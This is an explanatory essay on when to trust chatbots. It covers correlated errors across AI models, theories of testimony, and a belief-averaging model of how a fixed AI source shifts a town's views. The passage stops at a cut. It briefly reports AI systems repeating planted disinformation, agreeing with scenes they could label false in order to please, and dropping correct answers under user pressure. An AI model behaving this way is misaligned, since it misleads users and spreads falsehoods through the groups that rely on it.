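The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for relying on agreement in 1785. Suppose that n voters answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, that each is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and that their errors are independent. The jury theorem says that the majority is more likely to be right the larger n is, and that its chance of being right approaches 1. For an odd number of voters,

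chance that the majority is right = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Five voters who are each right 90% of the time give a correct majority 99.1% of the time. If p is below one half, the theorem works in reverse, and a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

Most of the benefit of asking several systems depends on their errors being independent. Suppose someone asks five AI systems a yes-or-no question, and each system is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong on 1 in 100,000 questions. Now suppose all five share half of their errors, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken web pages. All five will then be wrong on at least 1 in 20 questions. The table assumes that the remaining errors are independent.

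| | All errors independent | Half of errors common to all |
|---|---|---|
| All five right | 59% | 72% |
| All five wrong | 0.001% | 5% |
| Majority wrong | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.002% | 6.5% |

When five systems share some of their errors, their unanimous answers are wrong 6.5% of the time, only modestly better than the 10% for a single system. Yet all five agree on 77% of questions, compared with 59% when their errors are independent. A user who took frequent agreement as a sign of quality would rate the worse panel higher.

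Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a user can't distinguish a panel that is unanimously right from one that is unanimously wrong. They also show that disagreement is normal among good independent advisers. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent on 61% of questions. Too little disagreement can therefore be a warning that advisers share their errors. This warning sign is hard to use because advisers also agree when the questions are easy.

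Adding more systems doesn't remove the common errors. *Odds Law*, a mathematical paper from June 2026, proves that as a panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical member is more likely wrong than right. In the example that share is 5%, whatever the panel's size. If shared causes make all members less accurate but never push their accuracy below one half, a large enough panel still gets the answer right. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) is more pessimistic, finding that any positive correlation leaves some errors no panel can remove. It assumes a shared factor that can reduce accuracy without limit, so on some questions every member's accuracy falls below one half.

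*Odds Law* (2026) also gives a convenient way to express the loss. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of γ, then n members have votes as spread out as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/γ. In the example γ is about 0.47, so the five systems are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and any number of such systems would be worth at most 2.1.

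Asking one chatbot the same question many times is a different case. Sasahara and colleagues note that if the model and settings don't change, the answers are independent, but each is drawn from the model's own probabilities for that question. Asking ten times therefore shows only which answer the model favors. If the model has a 40% chance of answering correctly, each further attempt makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

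### How often AI systems share their errors

Several studies have measured how strongly the errors of different AI systems are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On a collection of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so switching from one leading chatbot to another may offer less protection against repeated errors than switching between two mediocre ones.

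The one-third baseline is too low, however, because some wrong answers are likely to mislead anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by estimating how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than expected. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for the pairs with the least similar. The researchers measured similarity by how much better a program compressed two models' texts together than separately. Knowing which company made each model would not have been enough to identify the more independent pairs.

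When AI systems share an error, their agreement misleads the user, even if they share it only because the question is hard for every model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the practical effect by testing nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the same formula the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. With independent errors, it would have been right on about 94%.

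All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Agreement was still informative, because unanimous answers were right 91% of the time and answers with any dissent only 63% of the time. Someone who consults several chatbots can reasonably treat disagreement as a reason to look further and agreement as mild support.

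The items were often ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the truth, so some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible readings. Ambiguity can't fully explain the result, though, because the nine models were also equivalent to only about two independent judges on another test, which had definite answers. Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Panels of people seem to be more independent, and Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent judges. But Kohli made that estimate by drawing labels at random from a pool, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

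*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a test from October 2026, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, so the paper concludes that polling models is no substitute for a better one. The figures also imply that the best model was right and the majority wrong on at least 6% of the questions. On those questions, a user who judged each model by its agreement with the rest would have marked the best model down for a correct answer.

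Most users don't know which model is best, though, and a majority vote may still be more accurate than a model chosen at random. Voting can help even when the voters differ only a little. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one language model in three ways to classify speakers at city council meetings. The three versions were right between 84.7% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The versions were given different examples and different stretches of the meeting, so some of their errors differed.

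Forecasts seem to show an even stronger connection, but the measure exaggerates it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini by asking for the probability of 568 political, economic and other events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The human range also comes from other research, so the comparison between models and humans is rough.

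Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasters were skilled and outperformed all three models, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Even before ChatGPT existed, though, the forecasters' errors followed much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on plausibility. The comparison covers only five topics, so the match could be a coincidence. But models learn from human writing and could plausibly pick up common misconceptions from it. Such an error would pass both tests, since several chatbots would repeat it and the user would find it plausible.

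### Many reports of one piece of evidence

Systems can also share an error because they draw on the same false story. The Decoder describes a test from August 2025 in which NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The story was false and came from the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that flood the internet with false stories for AI systems to pick up. Six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact: Mistral, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta's chatbot and Perplexity.

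If a user heard the story from one of those six chatbots and checked it with another of the ten at random, the chance of hearing it confirmed was five in nine. A web search might then have turned up dozens of sites with the same story. A good general record was no protection either, because Claude repeated the story despite having the lowest rate of false answers in NewsGuard's wider test. The case shows how one fabrication can look like wide agreement, but it gives no estimate of how often several chatbots repeat the same false story, because it is a single claim that NewsGuard chose to highlight and the systems have since changed.

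Treating repeated reports as independent counts the same evidence more than once, as when a second witness only repeats the first, and the error grows quickly with the number of reports. Suppose five chatbots repeat a claim from one article whose source has a reliability of 0.8. A user who initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.8, but treating the five reports as independent would raise it to 0.999. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

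Huang, Liu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tried to train language models not to count repeated reports as new evidence. Their method counts each distinct observation once, however many reports mention it. They wrote artificial sets of reports in which each report either added a new observation or repeated an earlier one and linked to the report it came from. They then trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to leave their confidence unchanged when a report only repeated an observation, and to change it by the right amount when a report added a new one.

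For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models only to give the correct probability for individual sets of reports. After eight rounds of passing on the same evidence, the confidence of these copies had shifted by the equivalent of a move from 50% to about 74%. With the new training, the shift was equivalent to a move from 50% to between 52% and 53%, a reduction of 89% to 91% in log odds. The new training also made the models respond more accurately to new evidence, with errors 41% to 44% smaller on the main measure, so they were not simply ignoring every report. The new method used nearly twice as many versions of each case, which may account for some of the gain.

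In this experiment, the researchers gave the models the links between each report and its source. Tools that trace claims to their sources would have to find those links themselves. Web pages often copy a story without naming the original, and a chatbot may have learned a claim in training with no record of where it appeared. The user who asked about Igor Grosu would have needed to discover that 150 websites and six chatbots were all repeating the same fabricated claim.

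## What trust in a speaker assumes, and what fails for machines

Few people check the source of what a neighbor or a chatbot tells them. They believe the neighbor anyway, and they are usually right to. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about why such trust is justified, and most of their answers rely on facts about speakers that were easy to take for granted when every speaker was human.

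### Two views of testimony

Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that nearly all philosophers accept that people learn from testimony, and mostly argue about how and when they do. David Hume proposed in 1748 that people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. This view is called reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. Elizabeth Fricker, a present-day reductionist, asks for evidence about the particular speaker, and thinks a hearer should stay alert for signs that the speaker is lying or doesn't know the subject.

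Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that nature had given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe others. In 1992 C. A. J. Coady added that nobody has personally checked nearly enough reports to support Hume's generalization. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that people are entitled to accept what they understand when someone presents it as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He held that an intelligible message normally indicates a rational source, and that a rational source is normally a source of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes anti-reductionists as holding that people learn so much from testimony only because they belong to a community of knowers. A rule of trust that suits such a community may not suit AI systems, which are new to it.

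Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that the polling place closes at eight. A reductionist argument for believing it, adapted from a definition in Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, would go like this:

1. The chatbot says that the polling place closes at eight.
2. The voter has evidence, other than somebody's word, that the chatbot is reliable on questions like this.
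3. The voter has no evidence that the answer is false or improbable.
4. So the voter is justified in believing that the polling place closes at eight.

Most voters lack evidence that a chatbot is reliable. They have checked few of its answers, and published test results are also testimony, which helps only if the voter has grounds for trusting the testers. Fricker's advice to watch the speaker doesn't help much either, because a chatbot can't look nervous and uses the same tone for good and bad answers. A reductionist can still trust a chatbot on subjects where they have checked its answers and found them reliable.

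The argument from default trust asks less of the voter:

1. A hearer may believe what a speaker presents as true, unless there is reason for doubt.
2. The chatbot is a speaker, and it presents it as true that the polling place closes at eight.
3. The voter has no reason for doubt.
4. So the voter may believe that the polling place closes at eight.

Applying this rule to chatbots assumes they are the kind of speaker it was made for, and that assumption is weak. Burge links an intelligible message to a rational source, but the link fails for a language model, which produces intelligible sentences whether or not anything has checked them. Training partly reproduces the natural tendency to tell the truth that Reid described, but it also produces a tendency to please. Some voters also have a reason for doubt. Those who have read Forum AI's finding that more than a third of chatbots' answers about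 elections contained an error should no longer trust an election answer by default. Knowing only that chatbots make mistakes isn't enough, since people make mistakes too.

Some philosophers, including Richard Moran, hold a third position, the assurance view. On this view, a speaker who tells someone something gives their word that it is true, and the hearer believes it because of that promise, without treating the promise as evidence. A chatbot's answer would therefore give no reason for belief unless somebody vouches for it.

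Hume wrote that people would have no confidence in testimony if experience hadn't shown that speakers generally remember well, lean toward the truth, and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. Reductionists use these facts as evidence that testimony is reliable. Defenders of default trust also need these facts to hold, because otherwise trusting by default would often lead people to false beliefs.

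### Believing what one says

If speakers usually say what they believe, a hearer can estimate their reliability without checking their statements. Suppose a mechanic is honest 95% of the time and has true beliefs about brakes 90% of the time. If the mechanic says the opposite of what they believe when lying, their statements are true 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time. A customer can judge the mechanic's honesty from their motives and competence from their training. People have often used cruder signs. The historian Steven Shapin found that in seventeenth-century England people trusted a gentleman's word more than a merchant's, partly because a gentleman was free of the money pressures that might tempt him to lie. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, uses this example to show how closely ideas of testimony depend on the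 speaker's character.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc argue that language models form no beliefs. They describe an answer as a path through a network of word fragments, with learned probabilities for each step, and say that nothing in the process separates true continuations from false ones. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine can't be insincere. As Álvarez and Espinosa explain, he thought that a machine whose output didn't match its internal state would simply have broken down.

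Experiments on recent models count against both claims. The models that Meyer and colleagues tested were usually more confident in their right answers, so something in the models separates true from false, though imperfectly. In the film experiment by Dutta and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash often went along with scenes that it could label as false. A working system trained to be agreeable could well behave this way, so the behavior isn't a breakdown, though it may not be lying either.

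A source may be worth believing even if it has no beliefs. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a schoolteacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from good textbooks. Her pupils still learn biology from her. Marchal and colleagues similarly hold that AI systems' outputs can be justified without understanding or intention if they reliably track the truth. This seems right, but people can't estimate a chatbot's reliability from its honesty and education, as they might with a human speaker, so someone has to measure it.

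### Answering for what one says

A speaker who tells others something takes on responsibility for its truth. If it turns out to be false, the hearer can complain, ask for the speaker's reasons or stop listening. Álvarez and Espinosa argue that testimony works because of such penalties. In their example, a driver can rely on a speedometer but can't be let down by it, whereas a doctor who misses a common disease deserves blame.

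Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue against machine testimony in *The Testimony Gap*. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting a claim means committing to defend it and to act as if it were true. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire and then carries on playing hasn't really asserted it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't assert anything because they can't bear responsibility for a claim. They conclude that a machine's output gives nobody a reason for belief unless a person vouches for it. They think people rarely notice this "testimony gap" because someone has usually vouched for a machine before they use it.

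Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion is too strong as a claim about evidence. Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things, and allows that anyone who hears the squawk can infer that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady also accept that someone could form beliefs from a machine's outputs after seeing over time that they match the facts. So a user who has checked a machine's outputs and found them accurate already has a reason to believe it. But the user has no one who must answer for the machine when it is wrong, and Sparrow and Flenady are right that "the machine said so" wouldn't excuse a person who had vouched for it.

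The law can sometimes hold someone responsible for what a machine says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered an airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was fairly easy because the airline was the obvious authority on its own fares. When a general chatbot gives the wrong closing time for a polling place, the people who wrote the training text, designed the model and built the search tool may all have contributed, but none of them chose the sentence. Freiman calls this the problem of "many hands" and leaves open how these people should share the responsibility.

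### Losing by being caught

People are more careful when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a mechanic can make an extra $200 by recommending a repair that a car doesn't need. Write G for that gain, V for the future business the mechanic would lose if the customer found out, and c for the chance of that happening. Honesty pays when

c × V > G

If the customer's future business is worth $1,000 to the mechanic, the mechanic makes more money by being honest as long as the chance of being caught in a lie is above 20%. If the customer is a tourist who will never return, that business is worth close to nothing, and only the mechanic's conscience or the risk of a bad review protects the customer.

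Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analyzed how people build reputations when others are unsure of their motives. They become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, so even a selfish person can have a reason to be reliable. But at some point that person may gain more by exploiting the reputation, as a con artist does by giving sound advice about small investments before recommending a large worthless one. A long good record is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness when much more is at stake than before.

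A language model has nothing corresponding to V, since it loses nothing when a user catches an error and never comes back. Training before release can partly replace punishment, because it makes the kinds of answers that score badly less likely. The model may then give careful answers even with nothing at stake. But common scoring methods reward guessing, so training doesn't always teach care. After release, a user's complaint changes nothing for other users unless the company acts on it.

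Concern for reputation doesn't always make people informative. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, proved that experts who want to look accurate typically don't report their observations truthfully, and can credibly convey only part of what they observed. Suppose it rains on 10% of days and a forecaster has a private instrument that is right 80% of the time. When the instrument indicates rain, the chance of rain is still only about 31%. A forecaster who can say only "rain" or "dry", and who mainly wants to be right, will say "dry", so the public won't learn that the risk has tripled. A model with no reputation to protect could report 31% if its developer trained it to.

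### Putting confidence at risk

*Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) describes confidence as a commitment, meaning that it invites the hearer's trust and puts the speaker's reputation at risk. Because a confident mistake damages that reputation more than a hesitant one, speakers have a reason to sound certain only when they have good evidence. This makes it sensible for hearers to give confident statements more weight.

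*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed that speakers lose credibility when they are confident and wrong. In an experiment described by the British Psychological Society, people compared two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. They at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that people assume confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they get evidence of how well the two match. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that adults discredited informants whose confidence didn't match their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not.

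People also care whether the confidence was justified. Pozzi and Mazzarella give the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong identical twin. In their experiments, confident speakers who turned out to be wrong kept people's trust if they had strong evidence, and confident speakers who were right by luck lost some of it.

All of this depends on hearers finding out what was true. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested what happens when they don't. In its first study, 184 people guessed the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with help from an imaginary advisor who was either 95% or 30% confident on average. For the first five photographs, the advisor was either always right or always wrong, and people learned the true weight each time. Confidence helped the accurate advisors, but the confident, inaccurate ones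 got low credibility ratings. This was an easy test, because an advisor whose 95% confidence was justified would get all five wrong only about once in three million tries.

In the second study, feedback about the advisors' accuracy was either unavailable or cost money. Under these conditions, confident advisors were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an advisor was, the less interested people were in buying the advisor's record, which would have shown whether that confidence was justified.

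Chatbot users are usually closer to the people in the second study, since they seldom find out whether an answer was right and checking takes effort. They are probably trusting confident answers out of a habit that works with human speakers, who have something to lose if they are wrong, but a chatbot has no such stake. A chatbot's answer deserves no extra trust for sounding sure unless tests have shown that the system sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

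Such tests could make up for the lack of a penalty for false statements. A label stating that a thermometer is accurate to within half a degree is useful even though the thermometer suffers no penalty for being wrong, because the manufacturer has checked it against a better one. The confidence figures that Meyer and colleagues obtained from recent models were similarly informative about trivia answers. But a user who gets an answer without a confidence figure has no comparable indication of how accurate it is.

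### Reconsidering when challenged

A listener who asks "Are you sure?" is testing the statement. Suppose a friend's statements about train times are right 80% of the time, and when challenged, the friend takes back 70% of the wrong statements and 10% of the right ones. A statement that survives the challenge is then about 92% likely to be right. The challenge is useless if the friend never takes anything back, or takes back half of all statements whether right or wrong, because a surviving statement is still only 80% likely to be right.

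An AI system may defend an outdated figure, or drop a correct answer because the user seems displeased. A chatbot's apology is therefore weak evidence that its first answer was wrong, unless something other than the user's tone prompted the apology.

According to Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a system can catch a new error only if new evidence reaches it, the check is independent enough of the original answer to expose a mistake, and the result improves the output. Reynolds considers the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory instrument that technicians have tested against known standards might produce it, and later checks could expose an error. A language model might produce the same sentence, with the same meaning, because such numbers are common in lab reports. The amount of lead in the sample could have affected the number the instrument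 reports, but not the number the model gives.

Even a model without search benefits from corrections that people made before its training. If doctors abandoned a treatment years ago, the training text probably reflects that. But the model needs a search tool to learn that doctors abandoned a treatment last week. With programming tools, a model can also run the code it has written, see that a test fails, and fix the mistake. Reynolds predicts that each tool will help mainly with the kind of error it can detect, but reports no experiment to test this.

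Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that accuracy alone doesn't justify relying on an answer. They think a system should also make its limits clear, keep doing so when the user presses it, and let users inspect and contest the basis of its answers. They have work such as medicine and law in mind. A doctor, for example, needs to see what an answer is based on to tell whether it applies to a particular patient. The same demands would be excessive for a trivia question.

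### The company behind the system

Even if the system has nothing to lose, its developer may. People already trust many products by trusting the people responsible for them. Someone who walks across a bridge is trusting the engineers who built it and the people who maintain it, and Freiman thinks trust in AI systems should likewise be trust in the people and institutions behind them. An AI company has far more future business at stake than any mechanic. It can also correct an error for all its users at once, which no individual speaker could do.

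But a company's reputation protects customers only if they notice errors and respond to them. Any one user is unlikely to discover an error, and those who discover one may stay because they mainly use the chatbot to write emails or code. So a false answer about a county commissioner race loses the company almost no business. The company has more reason to care about errors that journalists and testers can publicize, such as an absurd answer to a famous question.

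A company's stake is also in its chatbot's average performance. An editor can read a newspaper story before publishing it, but nobody at the company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. Sparrow and Flenady doubt that it is fair to hold people responsible for outputs they can't verify. Companies seem to share this worry, since warning users that the chatbot can make mistakes comes close to refusing to vouch for any particular answer.

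Sobel's point about cashing in a reputation also applies to AI companies. A company with a trusted chatbot could save money by sending more questions to a cheaper model under the same name. The savings would be immediate, while users might take months to notice that the answers had become worse. Sobel's analysis does not show that AI companies do this. The developer's reputation is therefore a reason to expect decent accuracy overall, especially on subjects that outsiders test, but it is weak evidence that any particular answer is correct.

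### One false reading from three sources

Suppose a driver wants to know whether the road over a hill could be icy. A roadside thermometer, a stranger at a gas station and a chatbot all give the temperature on the hill as 4°C, and each has been right about such things 95% of the time. The temperature is actually −2°C. The thermometer's sensor has drifted, the stranger was last on the hill at noon, and the chatbot used an old web page.

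If an AI system is an instrument to be judged only by its reliability, each of the three reports by itself should change the driver's credence by the same amount. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since it uses only the reliability of the source. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, describes how the philosopher Ernest Sosa extends the instrument view to people, treating language as an instrument through which hearers access other minds. Sosa thinks people earn the right to rely on an instrument by using it successfully many times.

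This view gives the right credence once the driver knows the 95% figure. A good record is evidence about the next answer, whether from a person or a machine. But the figure is much easier to find for a thermometer than for a chatbot, because a thermometer measures one thing. If it reads six degrees too high tonight, it will probably do so tomorrow, and a second thermometer would expose the fault. A chatbot can be reliable about cities with weather stations and unreliable about remote hills, and the driver may not know which record applies. Freiman instead objects that theories of instruments are about whether a signal, such as a fuel gauge reading, is reliably caused, and explain little about the content of sentences.

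Rico Hauswald has proposed a definition of epistemic authority that would cover AI systems. As Bell (2026) explains it in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, an authority is anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that people should believe what it indicates. If the driver now notices frost on the windshield, all three of the driver's sources might qualify. Bell objects that the definition is too broad, because it would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the idea for a different reason, arguing that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions.

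The label doesn't change what the driver should do about the frost. Some philosophers think an authority's judgment should replace the hearer's own reasons, and others think the hearer should weigh it along with everything else. A driver who let the chatbot's answer replace the evidence of the frost would drive onto the ice. Replacing one's own reasons makes sense when the authority has already taken them into account, as a doctor does after hearing the symptoms. The chatbot's answer can't take the frost on the windshield into account unless the driver mentions it.

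Freiman would classify the chatbot's report as "AI-testimony". To qualify, an output must state or imply a claim, an AI system must have generated it without direct human involvement, and it must seem to the hearer much like a person's statement. The roadside display doesn't qualify, and neither does a recorded announcement at a train station. The third condition is useful because it identifies the sources that people are likely to treat as they would treat a speaker, but it doesn't help the driver decide how far to believe the chatbot. Bell makes this complaint about new categories in general, and adds that Freiman's could exclude an essay that a student picked from several chatbots' drafts, even though a reader might learn from it.

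Bell prefers to treat a chatbot as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, and to ask which conclusions about human testimony carry over. A conclusion carries over if the features that support it in the human case have counterparts in the machine and no known difference between the two undermines it. For example, people can compare two chatbots by their track records and biases, as they do with human experts. Bell's main illustration is Amber Ross's 2024 argument that laypeople can reasonably defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow, so nobody being able to follow a model's reasoning need not rule out relying on it.

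This method works well if the user looks hard for differences. Bell matches an expert's assertion with an AI output marked as high confidence, but also notes that human speakers are vulnerable to the consequences of what they say in a way that AI systems are not. The experiments on witnesses and advisors suggest that this difference matters. If the stranger says "definitely 4°C", the driver can take "definitely" as some evidence, because the stranger would be embarrassed to be wrong. The same word from the chatbot is evidence only if tests have shown that its answers are more likely to be correct when it uses the word.

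Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more concerned with the effect on the driver. They use "Epistemia" for a situation in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. A search engine would have listed several weather pages, possibly with different temperatures. The chatbot might say that it is 4°C and that the road should therefore be clear, which sounds as though someone has already weighed the evidence. All trust saves effort, and the driver doesn't evaluate the thermometer either, but their concern fits the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which people with access to an AI model almost stopped saying "I don't know".

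The differences are clearest after the driver discovers the ice. The highway department can repair the thermometer, and its staff may have to explain why they hadn't tested it. The stranger, if the driver goes back, can say where the figure came from and will probably stop repeating it. The chatbot may apologize, but the next driver who asks could get the same answer. Sparrow and Flenady's testimony gap matters most here. The chatbot's report was as good as the others when the driver heard it, but its error is less likely to lead to a correction or to make anyone more careful.

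The table lists the assumptions behind trust in human speakers and what happens to each when the speaker is an AI system.

| Assumption | With an AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes what it says | Answers can track the truth without belief, but users can't judge reliability from character | Weakens |
| The speaker can be held to account | The system can't be, though a company sometimes can | Fails |
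| The speaker loses by being caught wrong | Training discourages some errors in advance, but a user's discovery costs the system nothing | Fails |
| Confidence is a commitment with a cost | Sounding sure costs the system nothing, and only testing can show what it is worth | Fails |
| The speaker reconsiders when challenged | Tools can bring in new evidence, but the system may also give way to pressure, and the next user may get the old answer | Weakens |
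| An institution's reputation backs the statement | The company has a stake in average accuracy, but little in a single answer | Weakens |
| The speaker is the same one as last time | Models change under the same name | Weakens |
| Different speakers make different mistakes | Systems share many errors | Weakens |
| A good record is evidence about the next statement | True for the same version and the same kind of question | Holds |
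| The hearer can understand the claim and compare it with other evidence | True whether or not the system understands it | Holds |

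## How far a source that never updates pulls a group

If a chatbot wrongly tells a driver that it is 4°C on the hill, the driver may repeat the figure at the next gas station to people who have never used a chatbot. How far the error moves a whole group depends on how its members combine what other people tell them, what the chatbot tells them and what they see for themselves.

### Averaging each other's beliefs

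The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of this in 1974. In it, as *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) explains, people repeatedly average the beliefs of those around them. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among the people they listen to, usually including themselves, and in each round

new credence = sum of (weight on each person × that person's credence)

Suppose a town clinic has started opening on Saturdays, and a resident has a credence of 0.6 that it has. The resident gives half the weight to their own view and a quarter to each of two friends, whose credences are 0.8 and 0.2. The resident's next credence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.55.

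If everyone gives some weight to their own view, and chains of listening link every member to every other, the group ends up with the same credence. This shared credence is a weighted average of their starting credences, in which the people with the most listeners count most. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) describes a 2010 proof by the economists Golub and Jackson that a large group of this kind can come very close to the truth if no member is too prominent, but a chatbot that everyone consults is about as prominent as a source can be.

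### Adding a fixed source

Suppose that everyone in the town also gives weight b to a chatbot that always says the clinic is closed on Saturdays. Write c for the credence that its answer expresses, which is 0 for a flat denial. Then

new credence = (1 − b) × average of the people one listens to + b × c

Subtracting c from both sides gives the gap between a person's credence and the chatbot's claim:

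new gap = (1 − b) × average gap among the people one listens to

Nobody's gap can be more than (1 − b) times the largest gap in the previous round. After t rounds, every gap is at most (1 − b)^t times the largest starting gap, so all the gaps shrink toward zero if b is above zero. The whole town therefore ends up sure that the clinic is closed, even if everyone began nearly certain that it was open and gave the chatbot very little weight. The size of b affects only how long this takes.

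| Weight on the source | Rounds to cover half the distance | Rounds to cover 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |

If a round is a week of ordinary conversation, a weight of 5% moves the town halfway to the chatbot's claim in about three months. Even if only some people use the chatbot, the whole town still ends up at its claim, though more slowly, as long as everyone else listens to a user, either directly or through other people.

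*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also adds AI to DeGroot's model with a separate weight for each person. But its AI system retrains on the group's beliefs, so it isn't a fixed source.

### Adding evidence from the world

In a real town, some residents would walk past the clinic on a Saturday and see people going in. Suppose that in each round everyone gives weight e to evidence of this kind, and that it always points to the truth. Then

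new credence = (1 − e − b) × average of the people one listens to + e × truth + b × c

Once beliefs stop changing, everyone has the same credence, because they all use the same weights. The group average on the right is then equal to the new credence on the left, and solving for it gives

final credence = (e × truth + b × c) / (e + b)

Here the clinic is open, so the truth is 1, and c is 0. With e at 0.2 and b at 0.05, the town's belief settles at 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, so a direct weight of 5% on the chatbot lowers it by 20 percentage points. The drop is much larger than the weight because people give the other 75% of their weight to each other, and conversation within the group only spreads beliefs that came from outside it. In the long run, only the 25% of weight given to outside sources matters, and the chatbot gets a fifth of that.

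| | b = 0.01 | b = 0.05 | b = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| e = 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| e = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

In this model, a town's robustness depends on the ratio of b to e. A town that gives a chatbot a weight of 10% but checks things often does better than one that gives it 5% and rarely checks. The worst change would be for people to check less because they ask the chatbot more. If e fell from 0.2 to 0.1 while b rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the final credence would drop from 0.8 to 0.4. Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments suggest this could happen, since access to AI led some people to give up answers they could have worked out.

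A less confident source would also do less harm. If the chatbot said that the clinic was probably closed but might have changed its hours, and people took this as a credence of 0.3 that it was open, the town would end at 0.86 instead of 0.80. People might give a hedged answer less weight, which would reduce the harm further.

By the same formula, if nobody in a town has any evidence on a question, the town will adopt a fixed source's answer as completely when it is correct as when it is false. If the chatbot is right about nine such questions in ten, the town will end up right about nine in ten, which is much better than not knowing.

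### People who never use the chatbot

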